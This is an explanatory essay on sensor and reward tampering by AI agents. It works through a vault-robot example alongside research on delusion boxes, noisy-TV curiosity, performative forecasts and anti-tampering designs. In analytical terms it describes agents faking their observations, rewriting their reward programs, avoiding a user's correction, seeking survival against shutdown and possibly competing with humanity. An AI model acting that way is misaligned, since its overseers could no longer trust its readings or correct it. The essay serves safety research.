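Here $\xi(o) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(o)$ is the agent's overall forecast, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one environment's forecast differs from it. If the forecast is the same under every candidate environment, every term is 0, so the agent expects to learn something only where the candidates' forecasts differ.

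This separates the two sources of surprise. The surprise an agent expects from its next observation is the entropy of its overall forecast, and this splits exactly into

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi) \;+\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \mathrm{Ent}(\nu).$$

The first sum is the expected information gain, and the second is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. In deterministic environments the second sum is 0, so improbable observations are always informative, and an agent can seek knowledge by seeking surprise.

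Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a thief is hiding behind the left door or the right one.

| What the robot looks at | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture that it told the box to show | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A clear view behind the left door | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A blurred view that is right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
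| Random pictures, 1,024 equally likely | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A surprise-seeking robot watches the random pictures, while an information-seeking robot looks behind the door. If only the blurred view is available, the information-seeking robot takes that, since a noisy sensor still provides some information. It may look at the random pictures until it is convinced that they are random, after which it can learn nothing more from them.

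The 2013 paper proves that its agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also shows that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. This property is useful against tampering, because a robot that can predict what a photograph over the lens would do doesn't need to try it.

An agent that doesn't tamper with its sensors may still be a bad guard. Hibbard objects that knowledge-seekers have a very specialised utility function and are still prone to harmful actions in pursuit of their goals. A robot that wants only knowledge has no reason to keep the diamond in the vault, and it might leave the door open to learn what thieves do.

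### The noisy television

Builders of practical curious agents usually settle for something they can compute, and prediction error is the obvious choice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave their agents the reward

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ turns an image into a shorter list of features and $f$ is a network that learns to predict the next features from the current image $x_t$ and the action $a_t$. The agent earns more when the prediction is worse. This is nearly the prediction-seeker's utility with the sign reversed.

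"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested agents in 54 simulated environments, rewarding them only for curiosity, measured as the error in their predictions. Depending on the choice of features, the agents scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games. They learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict. Staying in a dark room would also have earned them little reward, because the view would have been easy to predict.

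The researchers saw no attraction to noise in the games, so they built an environment to provoke it. The agent started in a 3D maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 only on reaching the goal. Agents with that reward alone never found the goal, while agents with curiosity added usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel.

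The television drastically slowed learning for both kinds of features tested, though some agents, given long enough, still came to reach the goal consistently. The experiment shows that this type of agent is drawn to noise and learns more slowly as a result, but it used only one purpose-built maze. The agents also did better than an idealised surprise-seeker, which would never leave the television.

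These agents didn't tamper under the definition of observation tampering, because the TV channel really changed and they saw it accurately. But like Hibbard's random box, the remote control let them produce surprising observations at will and collect reward for them without exploring further. Burda and colleagues add that true randomness isn't necessary. The same thing can happen when a weak learning algorithm, a model too simple for its environment or a partial view makes something unpredictable to the agent.

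### Predictors that can only watch

Statement 3 concerns an agent that chooses actions, which many predictors don't do. Suppose the owner trains a network on last year's vault footage to forecast each image from the ones before it. The footage is already recorded, and changing the network's parameters can't alter it, so the network can lower its prediction loss only by forecasting the footage better. The same is true of a language model in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text that people have already written.

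If someone falsified the footage before training, the network will learn the falsehood, but it had no part in it. Its incentives change when its outputs begin to affect the data that will later score it. Let $D_\theta$ be the distribution of observations that results when the network has parameters $\theta$. The expected loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_\theta}\left[-\log p_\theta(o)\right],$$

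so the parameters now appear twice. Changing them can lower the loss by improving the forecasts $p_\theta$, or by shifting $D_\theta$ towards observations that are easier to forecast. For recorded data, $D$ is fixed and only the first route exists.

Ordinary supervised training only adjusts forecasts to fit the data, even when it is also possible to change the data to fit the forecasts. It takes each batch as given and doesn't calculate how an adjustment will affect the next one. The data may still drift as a side effect, but training doesn't select for the drift.

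Some training methods can encourage a learner to influence its own future inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike study this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), where "auto-induced" means that an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. They built simple tests in which a learner can give up some performance now to make the next step easier. A learner designed to consider only the present step should not make this trade. However, learners sometimes made the trade when the researchers added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts the learner according to its results over a longer period. This process rewarded learners that happened to improve their own future inputs.

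"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" reports the same effect in a toy model of content recommendation, where strong meta-learners improved their performance partly by changing which users they served and what those users liked. Moving learners between environments during training, so that a learner doesn't benefit from a shift it caused, removed the behaviour in the paper's tests. This remedy requires several similar environments, which the owner of a single vault doesn't have.

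### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor without a robot body can still influence events if people read its forecasts. Economists and computer scientists call forecasts that do this performative. For example, if a respected forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, depositors who read the forecast may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail.

Suppose the owner publishes a nightly forecast $p$ of the probability that someone will steal the diamond, and thieves take a high number as a sign that the vault is easy to rob. The true probability of theft is then

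$$f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.$$

One forecast, 75%, is accurate after publication because announcing it makes the probability of theft exactly 75%. A forecast that is still correct given its own effect is called a fixed point.

Now score the forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and what happens, counting theft as 1 and no theft as 0. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster without influence gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. With influence, the expected penalty is

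$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.3 - 0.2p^2.$$

The penalty is 0.1875 at the accurate forecast of 75%, but only 0.1 at 100%. A forecaster that chooses its forecast to minimize the penalty therefore forecasts theft at 100%, even though it knows the real probability will then be 90%. It raises the risk of theft by 15 percentage points because a near-certain theft is easier to predict. The owner would have preferred a forecast of 0%, which would have cut the risk to 30%, but the penalty for that forecast is 0.3.

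Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson analyse the general case of this situation in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They show that the reports with the best expected score generally don't match what the forecaster believes, and they derive bounds on how large the discrepancy can be. In their simulations, the discrepancy was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points. If a question has two outcomes and there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects events, they can design scoring rules that bring the best report as close as they like to a fixed point. They prove this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

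A performative forecaster leaves every sensor intact and can change its observations only by changing the world, so the camera films a real theft and the footage at least contains evidence of it. The forecaster still has the same incentive that leads the prediction-seeker to the delusion box, since both are scored on how well their forecasts match their observations, and both can improve the match by changing what they observe. If its training treats each outcome as given, ignoring the forecast's influence, the forecaster has no reason to prefer announcements that make theft likely, though repeated retraining may still bring it to a fixed point. In this example, the fixed point is the 75% forecast, which is accurate but leaves the diamond at far greater risk than a forecast of 0 would.

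## What an agent still knows after it has tampered

An agent can falsify an observation without coming to believe anything false. Ring and Orseau touch on this when they compare a reward-seeker's use of the delusion box with human drug use. The reward-seeker only has to overwrite the reward in its observation. Unlike a drug user, it can still reason and receive information from the world. Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers have to replace what the environment sends with values of their own, so they no longer receive information from it.

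The goal-seeker may be blind only briefly. If its goal is to receive three images of the diamond in a row, it has no use for the box after the third, since it can reach its goal only once. A prediction-seeker benefits from a predictable picture at every step, so it has a reason to keep the box running.

An agent that seeks accurate predictions and makes a vault's camera feed replay last week's footage knows that the footage is old. It doesn't know what is happening in the vault now, but it avoids the false belief of a guard who thinks the footage is live.

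### Known and unknown corruption

Suppose the vault camera sends a verdict instead of an image. It reports "present" 99% of the time when the diamond is there and 5% of the time when it is not. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 19.8, which is the factor by which one such report multiplies the odds that the diamond is there:

$$\frac{P(\text{there} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{gone} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{there})}{P(\text{gone})} \times \frac{0.99}{0.05}.$$

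An observer who starts at even odds reaches 19.8 to 1, or about 95%, after one report. Five reports with independent errors bring the odds to $19.8^5$, or about 3 million, to 1.

Now suppose the robot has rewired the camera to always report "present". A guard who doesn't know this makes the same calculation as before and becomes almost certain that the diamond is there, even if the pedestal is empty. The robot knows that the report has a probability of 1 whether or not the diamond is there, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The robot has lost a source of evidence but hasn't been misled, and it still gives even odds after any number of reports.

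A little suspicion goes a long way. Suppose the guard thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has rewired the camera, and that this is equally likely whether or not the diamond is there. The likelihood ratio for five reports of "present" is then

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.99^5}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05^5} \approx 95,$$

compared with 3 million for a guard with no suspicion. A working camera would almost never make five errors in a row, so if the diamond is gone, a rewired camera is by far the likeliest explanation of the reports. More reports don't help either. After a hundred in a row the ratio is down to about 37, because a working camera would probably have reported "absent" at least once by then.

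### Treating one's own act as an intervention

The robot avoids being misled only if it treats the rewiring as an intervention, something it did to the camera, rather than as evidence about the diamond. A system that learned to act by predicting records of other people's behaviour may not do this.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, which like a language model learns to predict the next item in a record, is trained on the expert's choices and their results but not on what the expert knew. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

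Then the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as another entry in the expert's record, it assigns a 100% probability to the prize being in box 1, because the expert only ever opened the box with the prize. The real probability is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box the model opens. The mistaken and the correct calculations are

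$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta).$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that the model set $a$ itself. The correct calculation leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, because the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was. The model can still learn from the result of its choice. If it finds the frog in box 1, it should conclude that the prize is in box 2.

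Tampering can be evidence for one party and not for another. If robots tend to rewire cameras after losing a diamond, an owner who discovers the rewiring has evidence that the diamond is gone, but the robot learns nothing about the diamond from its own decision to rewire the camera.

Self-delusion can also keep a system from learning from failure. In a second example, Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model takes its own choice as evidence of which machine is best, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one by 6 (0.6/0.1). A loss should then divide those odds by 3 (0.75/0.25), so each losing play doubles the model's odds that it has chosen the best machine.

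In three sample runs of twenty rounds each, the model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of the runs. The model that treated its choices as interventions explored more and was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

An agent has to know what its acts cause in order to treat them correctly. The robot determines where the diamond is when it puts the diamond on the pedestal, but only what the camera shows when it puts a photograph over the lens. Ortega and colleagues stress that evaluating an intervention requires knowing the causal structure. They also mention a parallel in the brain. It sends a copy of each motor command to the sensory system so that people don't mistake their own movements for outside events, which may be why they can't tickle themselves.

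Ring and Orseau's idealised agents can't make this mistake. Their candidate programs take the agent's actions as given and account only for the observations, so an action never counts as evidence by itself. A language model is more exposed because it predicts its own words in the same way as the user's. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". It then reads its guess as part of the text so far, infers that Maxwell is the author, and repeats the claim with more confidence.

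Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy in a game with a 15-switch padlock. The player flips one switch per turn until they all match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random. A small model learned from games by experts who knew the whole code, so whenever an expert flipped one of the last five switches, the new setting was correct. When the model played, it guessed at those switches and still predicted that the padlock would open.

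The researchers measured the delusion as the gap between the model's forecasts of whether the padlock would open and the truth. They then trained the model further on its own games, labelling a game as a failure if the model hadn't found the code. This gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate rose only from 16% to 17%, so the extra training mainly improved its knowledge of whether it had succeeded. The result comes from a small model in an artificial game, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to later work.

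### What an honest reading is worth

An agent that has tampered without being misled may still want to know what is happening. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sketches the proof and describes earlier related work by Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

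Suppose the robot can either stay by the pedestal or chase a thief. Staying is right if the diamond is there, and chasing is right if it is gone. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The robot starts out believing that the diamond is equally likely to be there or gone, and the camera is working normally. For each report and choice, the table shows the probability that the camera gives that report and the choice is right.

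| Choice | Camera reports "present" | Camera reports "absent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Chase | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.5 |

Without looking, the robot has to commit itself to one row, which is worth 0.5. If it looks first, it can take the better choice in each column, for a total of 0.97. Writing $f(j,k)$ for the entry for choice $j$ and report $k$, the general result is

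$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k).$$

The two sides are equal only if the same choice is best whatever the camera reports. After the rewiring, the camera always reports "present", so the robot's expected value is 0.5 whether it looks or not. The robot loses 0.47 of expected value on this decision by rewiring its only camera.

The proof of Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and loses nothing by making the observation. It also assumes that making the observation does not change the facts that determine which choice is right. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and reviews the proof's presuppositions. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that the result does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single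 one, under the plausible decision theories for such agents. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to a form of uncertain evidence given as likelihood ratios.

For agents with a delusion box, the most important assumption is that seeing true observations doesn't interfere with the agent's goal. This holds for a reward-seeker that overwrites only its reward, so it has no reason to blind itself to the rest of the observation. It doesn't hold for a prediction-seeker, which risks a wrong prediction with every true image it receives.

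### Agents that have to survive

An agent that has secured its reward still needs to know about the world if something in the world could stop it. Later in their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever code is there. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

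According to Statement 6, the optimal reward-seeker with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. The argument covers a special case with two conditions. First, the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. Second, the part of the observation that carries information can hold everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, so the agent can falsify its reward without losing information.

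While its original code is running, the reward-seeker sets its reward to 1 at every step. Once the simpleton replaces that code, the reward is 0. The total reward is therefore the number of steps the original code survives, which is what the survival agent maximises.

In the vault, the robot would stop caring about the diamond, but it would care whether the owner was coming to erase its program, so it would watch the owner's office more closely than the pedestal. Its beliefs about threats might be very accurate, but those about the diamond might go out of date because it would have no reason to check the diamond.

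Statement 6 doesn't strictly show that the agent wants information, because the optimal agent already knows its true environment. The learning version does need information, and Ring and Orseau expect it to behave like the optimal one in the limit. They reason that the better a survival agent understands its environment, the better it can plan to avoid danger.

A more recent theorem supports this reasoning. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. To perform better or reach more complex goals, it needs a more accurate model. The theorem would probably apply to a robot that has to evade its owner in many different situations, but it might not apply to one that survives by a single trick, such as hiding in a cupboard.

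However, wanting to survive can also stop an agent from learning (Statement 5). Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it, and never deletes it after action 1. Once a survival agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again. It may then miss information that it needs to survive. For example, if a faulty power line in a corridor once interrupted a robot's program, the robot might avoid the corridor and never discover that it now holds the only spare battery.

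Ring and Orseau think a survival agent would generally avoid using the delusion box to alter its observations, because false observations give it no information about danger. They allow for exceptions, such as an environment that rewrites the agent's code unless the agent uses the box.

The other agents have a harder time because they must blind themselves to use the box. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. It might also pursue its goal without the box, unless that was too dangerous. A prediction-seeker faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", since it has to look at the world to live longer, but looking leads to wrong predictions.

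Whether the prediction-seeker should look at the vault depends on how dangerous the world is. Suppose it plans 100 steps ahead and makes no correct predictions after the simpleton replaces it. Looking at the vault every tenth step lets it avoid all danger, but it predicts wrongly half the time on those steps, so it makes 95 correct predictions on average. If staying blind carries a 1% risk of replacement at each step, it can expect only about 63, so it should look. If the risk is 0.01%, it can expect about 99.5 and should stay blind.

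Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe a tampering agent with a similar need for accurate beliefs in a Conversation article republished by The Decoder. The article summarises an argument they made with Michael Osborne. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, and the agent sees it through a camera. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen adds a program that reads the number from the camera image and passes it to the agent. At first, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera records, because the two have always matched.

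An agent can find out whether its reward follows the box or the camera by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 1 and the reward is 1. The agent then remembers a reward that didn't match the box, so it knows that its reward follows the camera. It learned something true by falsifying an observation, but only because it knew that the number came from its own paper.

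After tampering, the agent tries to make sure that the camera always sees a 1. It has to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people who might interfere, so it needs accurate knowledge of all of them. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with humanity for energy. Their conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent has no strong built-in belief about which number its reward follows, that it can test this without risking much reward, and that it can gain enough power to defeat human opposition.

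### Permanent damage and forgotten tampering

The robot can take a photograph off the lens, but it may not be able to repair a lens it has smashed. Suppose the robot destroys its only camera when it is certain that the diamond is in place, and it correctly believes that thieves have a 2% chance of taking the diamond each day. Its confidence that the diamond is still there after $n$ days is $0.98^n$, which is 82% after ten days and 55% after thirty. These are the correct probabilities given what it knows, so the robot isn't misled, but each day it becomes less sure that the diamond is in place.

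The robot's beliefs also become wrong if circumstances change. Suppose the thieves get better and the daily risk rises to 10% right after the robot destroys the camera. After thirty days, the chance that the diamond is still there is about 4%, but the robot puts it at 55% because it has no way of noticing the change.

Good's theorem gives the robot a reason to prefer tampering it can undo, because it may need an accurate reading later. But a reward-seeker may have a reason to prefer permanent tampering, because the owner can easily remove a photograph that is only taped on.

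The robot can also corrupt more readings than it realises, and it can discount only those it knows are false. If the camera's cable also carries the signal from the door alarm, feeding old footage into it might silence the alarm too. The robot would know to ignore the images but would still take the silence as evidence that nobody had opened the door.

That protection lasts only as long as the robot remembers rewiring the camera. If a power failure erases that memory, the robot goes back to using a likelihood ratio of 19.8 for each report of "present". After five such reports, it is as overconfident as the guard, who also doesn't know that the camera was rewired.

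I. J. Good regarded stored evidence as a record, so consulting it is itself an observation, which is worth making if it takes almost no effort. Suppose the robot is 40% confident that the diamond is there, and then the rewired camera reports "present". If the robot consults its record of the rewiring, it ignores the report and chases the thief, which is right 60% of the time. Without the record, it becomes 93% confident that the diamond is there and stays, which is right only 40% of the time.

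Training can cause the same loss even if nobody erases anything. Ortega and colleagues imagine a language model that is later trained on text containing its own output. Because the model treats this output as ordinary observations, retraining only confirms its delusions. The robot would have the same problem if its owner retrained its world model on a month of reports from the rewired camera. The archive would record a diamond every day, with no sign of which reports were false. Retraining worked in the padlock game because the researchers labelled each game with its true result, which an archive of falsified reports doesn't contain.

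## Agent designs that remove the reason to tamper

The agents that use the delusion box all score the inputs they receive. Designers could try to protect the sensors through isolation or encryption, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect these measures to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. Designers can instead change what the agent scores, so that it gains nothing by faking its inputs, even when it could do so easily.

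### Scoring the modelled world

In 2012 Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It picks the program $q$ that best combines a high prior weight with a good fit to the history:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

It then scores the hidden states that the model implies. If $z$ is one possible history of those states, the utility is

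$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u_\lambda(h, z).$$

Suppose the vault robot's utility is 1 if the diamond is on the pedestal in its world model, and 0 otherwise. If it is 90% confident that the diamond is there, its expected utility is 0.9. Putting a photograph over the lens would guarantee that the next image shows a diamond, but the robot's model includes the photograph, so its confidence would stay at 90% and it would gain nothing. It would also lose the chance to see a thief in time to stop the theft.

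The history has to include the robot's actions, because a robot that scored only its images couldn't take into account that it had blocked its own view.

In one of Hibbard's worked examples, tampering reduces the agent's reward. A hidden switch takes a new random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the switch's next position, and it can overwrite its own reading of the switch. If it leaves the reading alone, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average reward of 0.875. If it overwrites the reading, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker would overwrite the reading in the same world, because that makes the reading predictable.

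In Hibbard's other example, the agent's utility depends on a variable that never appears in its observations, so it has to infer the value from two others. The three variables follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a break at each step. He proves that this agent does not tamper with its observations, because it needs them to detect a break. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the whole model would gain nothing from further observations, so it would have no reason to falsify or protect them.

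Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a proof for a broad class of agents. He proves, however, that an agent won't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, because it judges the replacement by its current one. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent rewrites itself only for a strict improvement.

### Finding the diamond in the model

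Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to a particular variable in that model. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as a text description or a set of pictures, which the agent later matches to something in the model. His example is a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. The specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, but he assumes a matching algorithm without supplying one.

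Matching the wrong thing in the model would be worse than finding no match. A good model of the vault represents both the diamond and the camera image, which it has to predict. If the designers specify "diamond" with a thousand examples from a working camera, the examples fit both "a diamond on the pedestal" and "a diamond in the image". A robot that learns the second meaning will compute its utility from its model, as Hibbard prescribes, but it will still tape the photograph over the lens.

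*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) constructs a utility function with this flaw. It takes the state of the world as input but returns whatever reward the sensor would report in that state, so an agent that maximises it sets the sensor to the maximum. Everitt and Hutter show that the flaw disappears if the utility doesn't depend on the condition of the sensor. To check this, designers would need to know which part of the agent's model describes the sensor, and if the model is a neural network, they may have no way to tell.

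In his 2013 note, Hibbard concedes that a model-based utility function needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, he says, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This reasonably answers the worry about accuracy, since every design suffers from a bad model. But it doesn't help with the matching problem, because a model can forecast every image correctly even if it's unclear which of its variables represents the diamond.

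### Tracing the path from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same remedy with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and squares represent the agent's decisions, circles facts about the world, and diamonds rewards. An agent can have a reason to change something for the sake of reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

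They call tampering with the information that the reward program receives "RF-input tampering", where RF stands for reward function. The diagram for it has two important paths:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2, \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2.$$

On the first path, the action $A_1$ changes the state $S_2$, the observation $O_2$ shows the change, and the reward $R_2$ follows. The designers want the agent to earn reward this way. On the second path, the action changes $\Theta^O_2$, the relationship between the world and what the sensor shows. A design that removes the second path removes the reason to tamper. The diagrams can't establish that an agent has a reason to tamper whenever the second path is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another.

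In their grid world, an ordinary reward-seeker fills its view with fake diamonds. One remedy is a history-based reward, computed from the full record of the agent's actions and observations. For example, the agent could be rewarded only if it steps up once, steps right once and then stops, which moves the real diamond into the goal area. Fake diamonds would then earn nothing. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a reward exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. But a designer who already knew the right steps could program them directly. To be useful, the reward would have to cover successful routes that nobody had planned, which is hard because the agent can influence its observations.

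The other remedy, a belief-based reward, develops Hibbard's idea. The reward program calculates reward from the agent's belief state, its internal summary of everything it has done and seen, rather than from the latest image. That summary includes the agent's step onto the tile that adds fake diamonds, so the fakes change neither its beliefs about the real diamonds nor its reward.

This works in the grid world partly because the agent's view is accurate at the start and can become accurate again, since all the fakes vanish when the agent tries to add a fifth. A model trained to predict future observations therefore predicts better if it tracks the real positions of the diamonds. Everitt and colleagues note that training encourages a belief state to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. If the fakes were permanent, the real positions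 might never affect anything the agent saw, and the model could lose track of them without making worse predictions.

A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, but it is shorter and contains everything the agent uses to plan. However, the reward program has to interpret it correctly. Suppose the robot stores 90% confidence that the diamond is safe as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and further training changes the encoding so that the same belief is stored as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward program would now reward the robot for losing the diamond. A robot that foresaw this might resist learning in order to preserve its current model. Everitt and colleagues show that the robot has no such incentive if it plans as though its current model will stay in use. Even then, it could earn false reward by entering belief states that the program misinterprets, so designers would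 still need to identify how the model represents the diamond.

A belief-based reward also does not stop an agent from rewriting the reward program. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues use an idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an agent should use its current reward program to score imagined futures. They test the idea on paper in another version of the grid world, where the program mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

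| Agent | Best behaviour in the grid world |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Uses its current program and plans for the effects of later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current program and ignores later changes when planning | Neither avoids the user nor alters the program, and collects diamonds |

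The second agent protects its program from accidents, but also from its owner. The third accepts correction because it plans as if the correction would never affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues argue that this design can be combined with belief-based rewards, and that under reasonable assumptions the resulting agent has no reason to tamper with either the program or its inputs. One assumption is that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other people can inspect the program, because the agent might then want to change it to convince them that it is cooperative.

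### Reward as evidence about a goal

A designer who can't write down a utility function may still be able to reward good results. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown true utility function. The agent starts with a degree of belief $C(u)$ in each candidate $u$. After receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every candidate that assigns a different reward to $s$.

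With this alone, the agent still behaves like any other reward-seeker. It values an action by the utility it expects under the beliefs it will have after receiving the reward. The only candidate utility functions left by then are those that assign the state exactly the reward received, so the expected utility equals the expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the result with a chess player, but their numbers also fit the vault. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to the owner wanting the diamond guarded and 1/3 to the owner wanting it stolen for the insurance. A safe diamond has a utility of 0 in either case. A stolen one has a utility of −1 if the owner wants it guarded and 1 if the owner wants the insurance. If the robot lets a thief in and fixes its reward sensor at 1, it will become certain that the owner wanted the insurance and will value the theft at 1, having manipulated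 its evidence to favour a goal that is easier to satisfy.

The remedy is a constraint on the robot's actions. Let $B(r \mid s)$ be the probability that the robot will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r \mid s)$ the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$, according to its current beliefs about the owner. The robot may take an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state that the action could lead to. With the sensor fixed at 1, the robot is certain to observe a reward of 1 after the theft, but it gives only a 1/3 probability to the owner valuing the theft at 1. The constraint therefore forbids fixing the sensor. The robot may still let the thief in with the sensor working, but this has an expected utility of −1/3, so it guards the diamond.

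Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

which doesn't contain the reward at all. The robot can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can't expect in advance that an action will shift its beliefs in a particular direction. They compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should.

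The designers need the two sets of beliefs to agree whenever the sensor works, but they don't have to list forbidden actions or be able to tell from the agent's model whether it has altered its sensors. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the beliefs in a few states where the designers are sure of the sensor. In their toy experiment, with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state with a falsified reward of 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an intact sensor. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to extend it to longer sequences.

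### When rewards can't be checked

Calibration requires some rewards that are known to be correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn without them. In the paper's model, each state $s$ has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows everything about its world.

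If any corruption is possible, learning the true reward is impossible. For every world there is a mirror world in which each true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption changes to compensate, so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart and acts the same way in both. Its true rewards over $t$ steps satisfy

$$G_t(\text{world}) + G_t(\text{mirror world}) = t,$$

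so whatever it gains in one world, it loses in the other. The theorem that follows is that no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot might suspect the shower, but without further information it has just as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes.

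Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. The paper constructs worlds with plenty of true reward and at most two corrupt states, where the agent can go anywhere. Even there, an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward can do almost as badly as one that simply maximises observed rewards. With 100 states that might be corrupt, both can lose 99% of the available reward in the long run. The agent that treats rewards as evidence learns which state looks best, but never finds out whether that state is corrupt.

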